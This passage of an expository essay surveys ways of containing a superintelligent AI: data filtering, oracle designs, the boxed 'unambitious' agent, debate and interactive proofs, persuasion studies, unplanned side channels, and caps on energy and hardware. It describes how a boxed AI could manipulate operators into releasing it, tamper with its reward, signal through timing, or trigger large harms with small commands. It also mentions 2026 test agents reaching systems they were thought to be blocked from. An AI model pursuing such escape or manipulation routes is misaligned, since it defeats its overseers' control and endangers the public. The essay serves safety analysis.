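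*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. On questions about biological threats, the filtered models scored about as well as chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and their general ability did not suffer. They also withstood far more retraining on the missing material than models protected by other methods, up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens.

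Someone who has the data can undo that protection cheaply. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of reversing it at under $100. The data may cost much more, since O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating the datasets and tests they used.

Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of about thirty. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam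 questions and lost only a little ability in biology.

### What filtering left behind

O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions about biological threats, each with a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. Filtering had removed the facts, but the models could still use them when they were supplied. Adding a method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text prevented the models from using the passages, but no defence the researchers tested withstood retraining combined with such passages. A model that can search the web may therefore recover what its developers removed.

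Models can also work out some of the missing knowledge from related material. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences, with and without those from viruses. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered ones improved about 36% as much, though the figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%, without training on any sequence labelled as viral. Retraining the largest filtered model on the missing sequences restored its performance and cost at most about $80.

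Like Maiwald and colleagues, Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging. But they warn that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn from the few samples the filter misses. They cite GPT-2, a 2019 language model that picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. O'Brien has also written that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models improve. *DETER* (2026) adds training that suppresses the unwanted knowledge, but its experiments covered only medicine and models of up to about a billion weights.

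The researchers mostly wanted to stop people from misusing a model, so they removed specialised subjects. To stop a superintelligent system from manipulating its operators or breaking into computers, developers would have to remove what it knows about people and computers. Nearly every document reveals something about people, and a system that knew nothing about them would be little help with medicine or economics.

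Developers might do better to hide narrower information. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research on how AI systems could deceive their developers, and Rathi and Radford mention information about how developers monitor and test those systems. Filtering might hide particular facts, such as how a certain test works, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect it is much less effective against tendencies, like a willingness to comply with harmful requests, because these don't depend on precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

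A system might also infer from odd questions that someone was testing it, even if it had never read about such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved.

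## Limiting what the system can say and do

Developers who can't keep a system ignorant of people can still restrict what it sends out. The best-known proposal is an oracle, a system that affects the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines several ways to control an oracle and finds considerable challenges even with this narrow design.

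The machine in the sealed room is an oracle if its screen is its only output. Its answers can still have large effects, because people usually ask questions to act on the answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the danger with a deliberately pessimistic model. The oracle chooses one output from a list, and at least one output on the list would eventually lead people to release it, which brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward will choose such an output whatever the question.

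Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that are meant to stay safe even then. One limits the oracle to a short list of possible answers, and the other rewards it only for answers that nobody reads.

### Answers from a short list

Suppose investors want to know which of 32 companies' shares will rise most over the next week. A low-bandwidth oracle, which can send out only a few bits, would work as follows:

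1. The operators write a list of allowed answers, in this case the 32 names, and check that none of them could lead to the oracle's release.
2. The oracle picks one name. This conveys five bits, since 2^5 = 32.
3. The operators read the name and act on it if they wish.
4. A week later they rank the companies by how well their shares did. If the list has n names and the chosen company came r-th, the oracle's reward is (n − r) / (n − 1).
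5. The episode ends. The oracle must care only about the reward for this one answer.

The oracle scores 1 for naming the best company, 0 for the worst and 23/31 (about 0.74) for the ninth best. It would prefer to be released, but no answer on the list would release it.

Step 5 matters because several harmless answers can add up to a dangerous message. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, operators trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and the operators would have checked only the 32 possible five-bit answers, not the 1,024 pairs.

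The oracle may also influence the result it predicts. If it predicts that a company's shares will rise and investors rush to buy them, the price may rise for that reason alone. The design therefore suits questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it.

### Rewards for answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their other design a counterfactual oracle, because it predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Suppose the operators want to know a company's profit next quarter:

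1. The oracle gives a number, and a random device decides whether to hide it. The device might hide one answer in a hundred.
2. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
3. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward has to make an honest estimate the oracle's best choice. One reward that does this is −(F − o)², where F is the real figure and o is the oracle's answer. The oracle gets the highest expected reward by answering with its expected value of F. For example, if the profit is equally likely to be 0 or 10, an answer of 5 always loses 25 points, while an answer of 10 loses either 0 or 100, which is 50 on average.

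The oracle gains nothing by writing an answer that manipulates people. If people read the answer, the oracle has already received a reward of zero, and if the device hides the answer, there is nobody to manipulate. The operators can therefore allow answers of any length.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network and 26 invented companies. When the network's prediction stayed hidden, each company made a fixed profit. When the prediction was public, the company made 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the prediction, so a company with a fixed profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not. People who read a prediction therefore got an accurate estimate of what the company would have made if the prediction had stayed hidden, rather than what it actually made.

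This is an advantage for warnings, because people who ask about a future danger hope to prevent it and so want a prediction that their own response will make false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answer is hidden only in the world model the oracle plans with, so the operators never have to discard a real answer.

The automatic system must be able to score the answer, and the oracle must have no influence over that system. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. When an answer is hidden, the operators also can't ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

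Both designs assume that the oracle tries to maximise its reward for the current episode. If Turner is right that training need not make a system want reward, the oracle might have quite different goals. The short list would still limit what it could say, but hiding the answers would no longer protect anyone.

### An agent that shares a box with its operator

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) allows much richer answers. The operator sits with the agent in a sealed room, and the episode ends when the door opens. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. If he presses the button to leave, the agent receives zero reward for every remaining step, and the door opens only after that.

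Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in the argument that power outside the room should be useless to the agent because it values only the current episode's rewards. As with the camera that reads a number off a box, the agent's experience will fit more than one theory of what its reward is. The reward could be the number the operator types, or whatever number the computer's memory holds. Both theories predict the same rewards as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But under the second theory, the agent might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory.

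To fix this, they make the agent give less initial weight to theories that need a lot of memory to work out what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a theory that needs twenty extra units starts with about a millionth of the weight. They hope the agent will treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut, because tracking it as well as the room would take more memory.

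Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards the agent always plans with a harmless theory, one in which its actions cannot affect its current rewards by way of the outside world. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some of the early episodes. The results depend on several assumptions:

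- The theories that the agent considers at the start include the true one. To ensure this, the agent must consider so many theories that no real computer could run it.
- Every sufficiently accurate but harmful theory needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence for this, from a set of learning programs that used more memory in larger simulated environments.
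- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- No information leaves the room while the door is shut.

The safety result also holds only in the limit. It gives no date by which the agent becomes harmless, and an operator couldn't tell whether that date had passed. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside to make plans there. This is plausible, but they call the argument hand-waving, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the paper, still contains only informal claims about the period before the agent becomes harmless.

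An unambitious agent can also give bad advice. It has an incentive to give an answer that convinces the operator, which will be correct only if he is good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people could discover the mistake and try again. That is true of a faulty proof, but a faulty dam design that convinced the operator could kill people before anyone noticed the flaw.

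### What a single bit can do

Limiting the low-bandwidth oracle to a few bits doesn't by itself make it safe, because the limit only determines how many different messages it can send. Twenty yes-or-no answers select one of 1,048,576 messages, and what follows depends on what people or machines do with that message. If a library numbered a million books and delivered whichever one the answers selected, twenty bits would be enough to fetch an entire encyclopedia.

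A village committee asks the system whether it will rain on Saturday. The committee will hire a tent for £300 if the answer is "yes" and go without one if it is "no". Even if the system chooses its answer to do as much harm as it can, it can only waste £300 or leave some guests wet.

A military officer asks the same system whether the traces on his radar are incoming missiles. If the answer is "yes", his country launches its own. The system again sends one bit, but a false "yes" could kill millions of people.

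In both cases, the worst the system can do is to pick the answer with the worst consequence:

worst harm = the largest of harm(response to answer 1), …, harm(response to answer n)

A limit of k bits allows up to 2^k responses, but k has no bearing on how harmful each one is. A short list of possible responses is useful because people can review it in advance. If there are only two, the committee can decide what it would do after each and make sure it could accept either outcome. At one minute each, reviewing all 1,048,576 possible twenty-bit responses would take one person about two years without sleep.

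An operator can therefore limit the system's effects by restricting the responses to its answers, as the metal stop on the chemical plant's valve does. If every permitted response is acceptable, the result will be acceptable even if every answer is a lie. The officer cannot make his question safe this way while one of the responses is a launch. He would have to change the response to a "yes", for example to only waking a second officer who has other instruments.

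### When a weaker party can check a stronger one

Operators could also accept answers that they can check themselves. Suppose an operator asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,000,000,016,000,000,063. Finding them by trying one divisor after another might take a billion tries. If the system answers 1,000,000,007 and 1,000,000,009, the operator can multiply them by hand in a few minutes. A wrong answer will fail this test regardless of the system's intelligence or goals.

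Some claims have no such short answer to check, but the operator may still be able to test them by questioning the system. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one.

Suppose a colour-blind operator holds two balls that look identical to him, and the system, which has a camera, claims that they are different colours. He puts them behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows them again and asks the system whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the system can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, nothing it sees depends on the coin, so it will be right only half the time, however intelligent it is. Its chance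 of answering correctly twenty times in a row is then 1 in 1,048,576.

The operator can check a fact he can't see, but he has to be sure that the coin is out of the camera's view and that neither ball has a scratch that distinguishes it from the other.

Computer scientists proved around 1990 that, in an interactive proof, a verifier with a reasonable amount of time can check any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. "Reasonable" here means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory form the class PSPACE.

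These proofs require every step of the computation to be specified in detail, which is a problem if one step is a person's judgment. A proof method "relativizes" if it still works when the computation consults a black box, whose inner workings nobody can see, and the classic interactive proofs do not relativize. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, holds that results of this kind must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

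This is one reason researchers study debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and the verifier decides who is right. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) notes that debate can in theory settle every problem in PSPACE. The original proposal assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that a later version drops this assumption but solves a more limited class of problems.

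*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a form of debate with cross-examination. One debater claims that a long computation with random steps will end in "yes" at least two times in three. At each step, this debater states the probability of the next bit. If its opponent accepts the probability, the computation moves on. If the opponent objects, the verifier settles the disputed probability and the debate ends. The verifier judges only a single step of a computation that he could not carry out himself.

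But debate works only if one debater is willing to expose the other's errors. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* objects that this in effect gives the verifier a powerful AI system on his side, although people most need such checks when they don't know whether they can trust any system. It proposes that the verifier use his control of the prover's computer to return the prover to an earlier point in the conversation, which he could not do with a human witness.

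### Why "this plan is safe" is hard to check

All of these methods start from an exact claim, such as "these two numbers multiply to that one" or "this program never opens the valve past 10 units". The claim "this plan is safe" is too inexact to prove. Someone would first have to specify which outcomes count as harm, how far into the future to look, and how the world responds to each step of the plan.

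Suppose a system proposes to eliminate malaria by releasing modified mosquitoes. A verifier could check a calculation showing that the modification would spread through a simulated population in forty generations. Even if the calculation were correct, the simulation might be wrong because it left out a bird that eats mosquitoes or a related species that breeds with them, and a proof about the simulation would not reveal the omission. People would also have to decide whether eliminating malaria justified losing some birds, which a calculation cannot settle.

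Engineers routinely handle smaller versions of this problem. They can check that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes if its steel is as strong as the supplier claims, and then test a sample of the steel. Operators could similarly break a plan into claims they can prove, claims they can test and claims they have to judge. The system might be able to influence their judgment of the last group.

### The operator as part of the channel

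If an operator reads the system's answer and acts on it, the system affects the world through the operator. How much it can do this way depends partly on how easily it can change what the operator believes and does.

In the 2000s, some people acted out this situation in informal role-plays, and Armstrong and O'Rourke report that the player playing the machine persuaded the other to release it surprisingly often. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on persuasion. It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the three experiments on opinions, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges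 and lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had.

The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's additional shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
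| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best could win £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then invited 43 of them back for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The gap with the AI in the same experiment was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

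The researchers closed the gap between the AI and the coached debaters only by holding the AI to about the debaters' message length and pace. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. With the limits in place, the AI's lead fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

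In the last experiment, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations.

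Unlike these participants, an operator knows he is talking to a machine, may have training and strict rules, and has more at stake than a pound. Nobody in the study tried to get people to break a rule they had promised to keep. But an operator might talk to the system every day for years, and he could do something irreversible within an hour, before the effects of persuasion faded. A superintelligent system would presumably also be more persuasive than the ones in the study.

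The result for the slowed AI is encouraging for limiting a system's outputs, because it suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Limiting the length and pace of its messages would have removed that advantage, but the AI would still have been persuasive, since the slowed version was as good as a champion debater.

Operators might also try to hide their identities so that the system couldn't tailor its arguments to them. Researchers disagree about how much this would help. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation made little difference.

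If a committee limits the system to answering "yes" or "no" and decides in advance what to do after each answer, the operator's judgment matters less and the system has little opportunity to persuade anyone. What happens after a free-text answer depends on how the reader interprets it.

### Channels that nobody planned

Every design so far assumes that the system can affect the world only through the channels its builders intended. A screen that shows only "yes" or "no" may convey more than one bit, because the operator also sees how long the answer took. If the delay can be anything up to a minute and the operator notices it to the nearest second, the timing could carry almost six more bits. The builders can prevent this by making the screen always wait a full minute, but only if they anticipate the problem.

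Cohen and colleagues sketch a box that shows how far builders might have to go. The operator sits in a glass room inside two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, with a metal cage to block radio waves. He types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, explosives destroy the installation and kill him. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether he could signal by blocking neutrinos, but dismiss the idea because a human body stops only about one every few years.

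The argument that the box is sealed starts from a list of the ways information can travel: matter waves such as sound, packets of matter, light and gravitational waves. The list looks complete within known physics. Builders would also have to construct the box without mistakes and maintain it for years, and nobody has built one.

Computers that run AI systems today are far less isolated than this. In 2026, AI agents under test reached external systems that their developers thought were blocked, and in some cases the developers didn't notice for weeks. These agents were much less capable than a superintelligent system would be, so the incidents are strong evidence against trusting a developer's description of a boundary without checking it.

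Delays in discovering breaches matter as much as the breaches themselves, because an operator cannot cut a channel until he learns that it exists, and a system that acts quickly could do a great deal in a few weeks. Developers therefore need a way to detect unexpected traffic without having predicted its route. For example, an outside meter on the data line would register any traffic on that line, though it would miss anything that left by another route.

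### Narrow answers and useful ones

The safest outputs are usually the least informative. Suppose people want a vaccine. They could list 32 candidates designed by their own chemists and ask the system to choose one. The answer takes five bits, and at worst they spend months testing the worst candidate on the list. But the system can't suggest a vaccine nobody has thought of, which is probably why they wanted a superintelligent system.

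They could ask it to write the vaccine instead. The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19 is a strand of RNA about 4,300 letters long. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits, and the whole sequence takes about 8,600 bits, or roughly 1,700 five-bit answers. Nobody could list all the possible sequences in advance, let alone check them. Judging the answers one at a time would not help either, because a few letters of a vaccine are neither safe nor dangerous by themselves.

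An unread-answer oracle could help with part of this task. The operators could ask it how many people in a planned vaccine trial would fall ill, since an automatic system could score that prediction. They would have to run the trial whenever the answer stayed hidden, and they would still need someone to design the vaccine.

The boxed agent could print the vaccine's full sequence and an explanation of how it works. The operators would then have to rely on the agent's lack of ambition (and the proof doesn't establish when that begins) or on tests of the vaccine. Laboratories and regulators already test vaccines rather than simply accept the companies' word. These tests take years and can detect only harms that appear during the testing period and that someone has thought to measure.

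## What a limit on energy and hardware restricts

A power cable is much easier to check than a vaccine design, because a meter measures the current whatever the machine is thinking. The argument from energy and hardware relies on this kind of control, and its premises are:

1. Thinking and acting both take energy and matter.
2. Intelligence cannot repeal a physical law.
3. A cap on a system's energy and hardware therefore caps how much it can compute and do.
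4. The cap therefore also limits how much harm the system can do.

If people can hold the supply of energy and hardware fixed, premises 1 to 3 are strong, but they don't provide enough support for premise 4. Whether people could keep the supply fixed is a separate question.

### From physical law to computation

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Erasing one bit releases at least this much heat:

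E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that draws one megawatt can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁶ bits per second, whatever its design.

The limit applies only to erasing information. A computer that never erased anything, called a reversible computer, could in principle run on almost no energy. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, accept the principle but doubt that such a machine could work fast enough. A reversible computer would also have to store its intermediate results or undo them step by step, so a cap on hardware would still restrict it.

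Today's chips are far from Landauer's limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 blog post, puts the minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers below 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Based on NVIDIA's specifications, its current systems use nearly three million times as much for an 8-bit operation. For now, engineering limits how much a megawatt can compute, so that amount can rise as engineering improves.

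Premise 2 does not require people to know every physical law. A guard in 1900 who listed the energy stored in a sealed room would have counted a kilogram of uranium-235 as an inert lump of metal. Fission can release about 80 trillion joules from it, enough to run a one-megawatt machine for two and a half years. Fission obeys the conservation of energy, but it draws on a supply that earlier physicists had not counted. A cap therefore has to cover the energy already inside the boundary, including in batteries, fuel and materials, as well as the energy that comes in through the cable.

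### How many brains a megawatt could run

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). In a summary for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, though a reasonable range runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

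NVIDIA's Rubin chip is an accelerator, a processor specialised for the calculations in AI systems. According to the company's NVIDIA datasheet of June 2026, one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and some of its comparisons assume 1,800 watts per chip. A data centre also needs power for networking, cooling and other processors. NVIDIA puts 40,000 of the chips in a 100-megawatt site, or 400 per megawatt. One megawatt therefore buys

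400 × 4 × 10¹⁵ = 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

Dividing by Carlsmith's figures gives the equivalent of 16 to 160,000 brains, with 1,600 at his middle figure. These numbers assume peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach, and software that can do what a brain does.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a megawatt would power 50,000 of them. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it is about thirty times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's system, but if it performs 10¹³, NVIDIA's system is three times as efficient as the brain.

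Because of this uncertainty, operators who wanted to hold a system to the computing power of a single brain would have to choose a limit somewhere between 6 watts and 63 kilowatts. Even the right limit might not hold the system to human ability. Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and the brain's methods may not be the most efficient. A system with better methods could do more with the same number of operations.

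### The same megawatt three years later

Training methods have so far improved quickly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, with a margin of error from 5 to 14 months. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year.

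If both trends continued for three years, the gains would be:

- from algorithms, 2^(36/8), or about 23 times;
- from hardware, 1.4³, or about 2.7 times;
- from both together, about 62 times.

| Operations per second to match one brain | Brain-equivalents on 1 MW now | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 160,000 | about 10 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 1,600 | about 100,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16 | about 1,000 |

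The last column shows how many brains' worth of operations today's methods would need to do the same work. Given the margin of error in Ho and colleagues' estimate, the combined gain could be anywhere from 16 to 400 times. Their estimate is for training, and the computation needed to run a finished system may fall at a different rate. NVIDIA claims a faster improvement from hardware, with up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its earlier GB200 system, but this is the manufacturer's figure for one language model.

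A fixed electricity cap therefore allows more effective computation every year. To keep the system's effective computation constant at the combined rate of improvement, operators would have to cut its supply from one megawatt to about 16 kilowatts over the three years. The cut could be smaller if they installed no new chips, since that would remove the gain from hardware. Algorithms could still improve without anything new from the operators, because a system that can rewrite its own program might find better methods by itself, and much faster than people have.

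### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan argue that a superintelligence running on present-day computer chips would need more power than any country could supply, so one is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. If they were right, nobody would need to impose a cap.

Their estimate starts from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss project that simulates brain tissue in fine biological detail:

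1. Simulating 10 million mouse neurons took about 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about ten thousand times as many neurons, so simulating one would take 2.7 gigawatts.
2. Stiefel and Coggan put the brain's own consumption at 12 watts and conclude that it is 9 × 10⁸ times as efficient as the computer.
3. The simulation ran 30,000 times more slowly than real tissue. Correcting for this raises the ratio to 2.7 × 10¹³.
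4. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, so they assume that a superintelligence would need three times the capacity of the humans it surpassed.

Surpassing one person would then take 12 × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 3, or about 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Surpassing all eight billion people together would take 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's output.

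Step 2 has an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10⁸. Correcting this reduces the totals to a quarter of their stated values, but the smaller one is still 200 times American capacity.

The serious problem is that Stiefel and Coggan use a biological simulation as the measure. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator while it added two numbers would use vastly more energy than the addition itself, so the simulation would be a poor measure of the energy needed to add. Stiefel and Coggan reply that a machine need not copy the brain's structure but must perform the same amount of computation, and that greatly simplified neurons are not enough. But they don't show that the brain's ability depends on all the detail in the simulation. At the top of Carlsmith's range, one brain-equivalent on NVIDIA's chips takes about 63 kilowatts. Stiefel and Coggan's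 figure for matching one brain is about five billion times higher.

Later progress also counts against Stiefel and Coggan's method. They estimated that matching even one person would take 270 times the capacity of the American grid, yet by 2026 AI systems in ordinary data centres were out-persuading champion debaters. Their forecast has not failed, because they excluded success in limited domains and nobody has built a superintelligence. But each new ability that a machine acquires on a few megawatts or less makes it harder to believe that the remaining ones require the capacity of a thousand national grids.

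### Whether efficiency prevents a rapid takeover

Jacob Cannell, who has worked on graphics processors and machine learning, draws a more limited conclusion from physics. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he argues against a scenario in which a system slightly more intelligent than people rewrites its own code, becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient, and kills everyone within days using tiny machines. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, as evidence that large gains are possible.

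Cannell's reply depends on his earlier post *Brain Efficiency*, which estimates that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limits for a conventional computer of its size. He says a reliable bit needs around fifty times Landauer's minimum energy, and sending signals along wires uses more energy at every step. He puts the chips of 2021 within a factor of ten to a hundred of their practical limits. If matching the brain uses up most of the available improvement, a system that has just matched it can't become a million times more efficient on the same hardware.

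*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that these are engineering limits. A computer can use a large amount of energy to represent a bit reliably and then recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Thermodynamics also sets no minimum energy for moving information. For example, a full hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which do not recover this energy, and conceded that he should have said so more consistently.

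A prize contest on the question produced a more concrete objection. Cannell had put the minimum energy for sending a bit along a wire at roughly 10 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). One winner calculated that a commercially available coaxial cable could do it with about 0.05 femtojoules per millimetre. A thick cable could not replace the wires inside a chip, but the calculation suggests that Cannell's figure is not a limit set by physics. The organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, wrote in the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he had become "much more skeptical".

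In another reply, a commenter accepted Cannell's physics but wrote that a superintelligence could simply build a brain the size of a factory. Efficiency limits how much thinking a system can do per watt, but a system with more power can do more thinking. Even if each artificial brain needed the 10 watts that Cannell assigns to a human brain, a one-gigawatt power station could run 100 million of them.

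This reply does not work against a cap, because the cap would stop the system from building the factory. Cannell's argument is therefore more useful to people who control the supply than to people who hope physics will protect them without a cap. If he is right, better chips could get at most a hundred times more computation from the same electricity. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach that limit in about fourteen years. If his critics are right, operators might have to keep tightening the cap for much longer.

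Building power stations and chip factories also takes time. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) makes this point against the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted that the most advanced AI models would run on 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030. According to the essay, AI will soon outsmart people, as Aschenbrenner claims, but limits on energy and data will prevent an explosion in its abilities. A computing cluster of the size he predicted would need new suppliers, permits and construction across the economy, and work that people have to do is slow. The dates in his forecast have not yet arrived. Construction delays limit how fast a system's supply of energy and hardware grows, but they don't reduce the supply it already has.

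### A spark and a fire

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener distinguished power engineering, which aims to deliver energy without wasting it, from communication engineering, which aims to deliver a message accurately and in which the amount of energy it carries usually matters little. Much of the harm a superintelligent system could do would come from its messages, but Premise 4 treats the system as a problem in power engineering.

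A spark of less than a thousandth of a joule can ignite natural gas mixed with air. Each cubic metre of gas then releases nearly 40 million joules. All of that energy was in the gas already, and the spark only released it. Engineers call the ratio of output to input the gain:

energy released = energy of the signal × gain

A cap limits the energy a machine can use, but the energy its signals can release depends on what they reach. For example, 100 million cubic metres of water falling 100 metres from a reservoir into a valley would release about 10¹⁴ joules, three times what a one-megawatt machine uses in a year. If the machine can send a command to the dam's gates, it could flood the valley without a bigger power supply, because sending the command might take less than a joule.

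Living things can also amplify the effect of a small amount of energy. A virus reproduces using energy and materials from the cells it infects, so whoever designs one doesn't have to provide the energy for an epidemic. Cannell concedes that an AI system could kill much of humanity with an engineered virus, although he expects this to be difficult. People who act on a message also use their own energy, not the sender's. A dictator's brain runs on about 20 watts, but dictators have started wars by commanding soldiers, factories and fuel supplies.

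High energy use is also a poor indicator of danger. A steelworks may draw a hundred megawatts all day without harming anyone.

Defenders of premise 4 can answer that a harmful message may take little energy to send but a lot to find, because designing a virus or a persuasive lie takes computation. The cap does limit that computation, but it still allows a lot. A person's brain uses about 175 kilowatt-hours in a year of planning, and a one-megawatt machine uses that much in under eleven minutes. A cap low enough to prevent harmful plans would have to be below what a clever person's brain uses, and few people would want a system that limited.

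Premise 4 is therefore true only of harm that requires the system's own energy. To limit other harm, operators would also have to control what the system's signals can trigger, with measures like the metal stop on the valve or a short list of permitted responses.

### Speed, copies and physical work

A cap is much more reliable against things that scale directly with supply. Speed is one of them. Cannell estimates that a machine as efficient as the brain would use 10 watts at the brain's own speed, about 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed, and about 10 megawatts at a million times. One megawatt could then run the following:

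| Speed, compared with a brain | Power for each copy | Copies on 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 W | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 kW | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 MW | none |

The system can run each copy faster by running fewer copies, but it cannot increase both speed and number. Whatever the mix, it gets at most 100,000 years of brain-like thought per calendar year until its methods improve. This cap gives little indication of how good each thought is.

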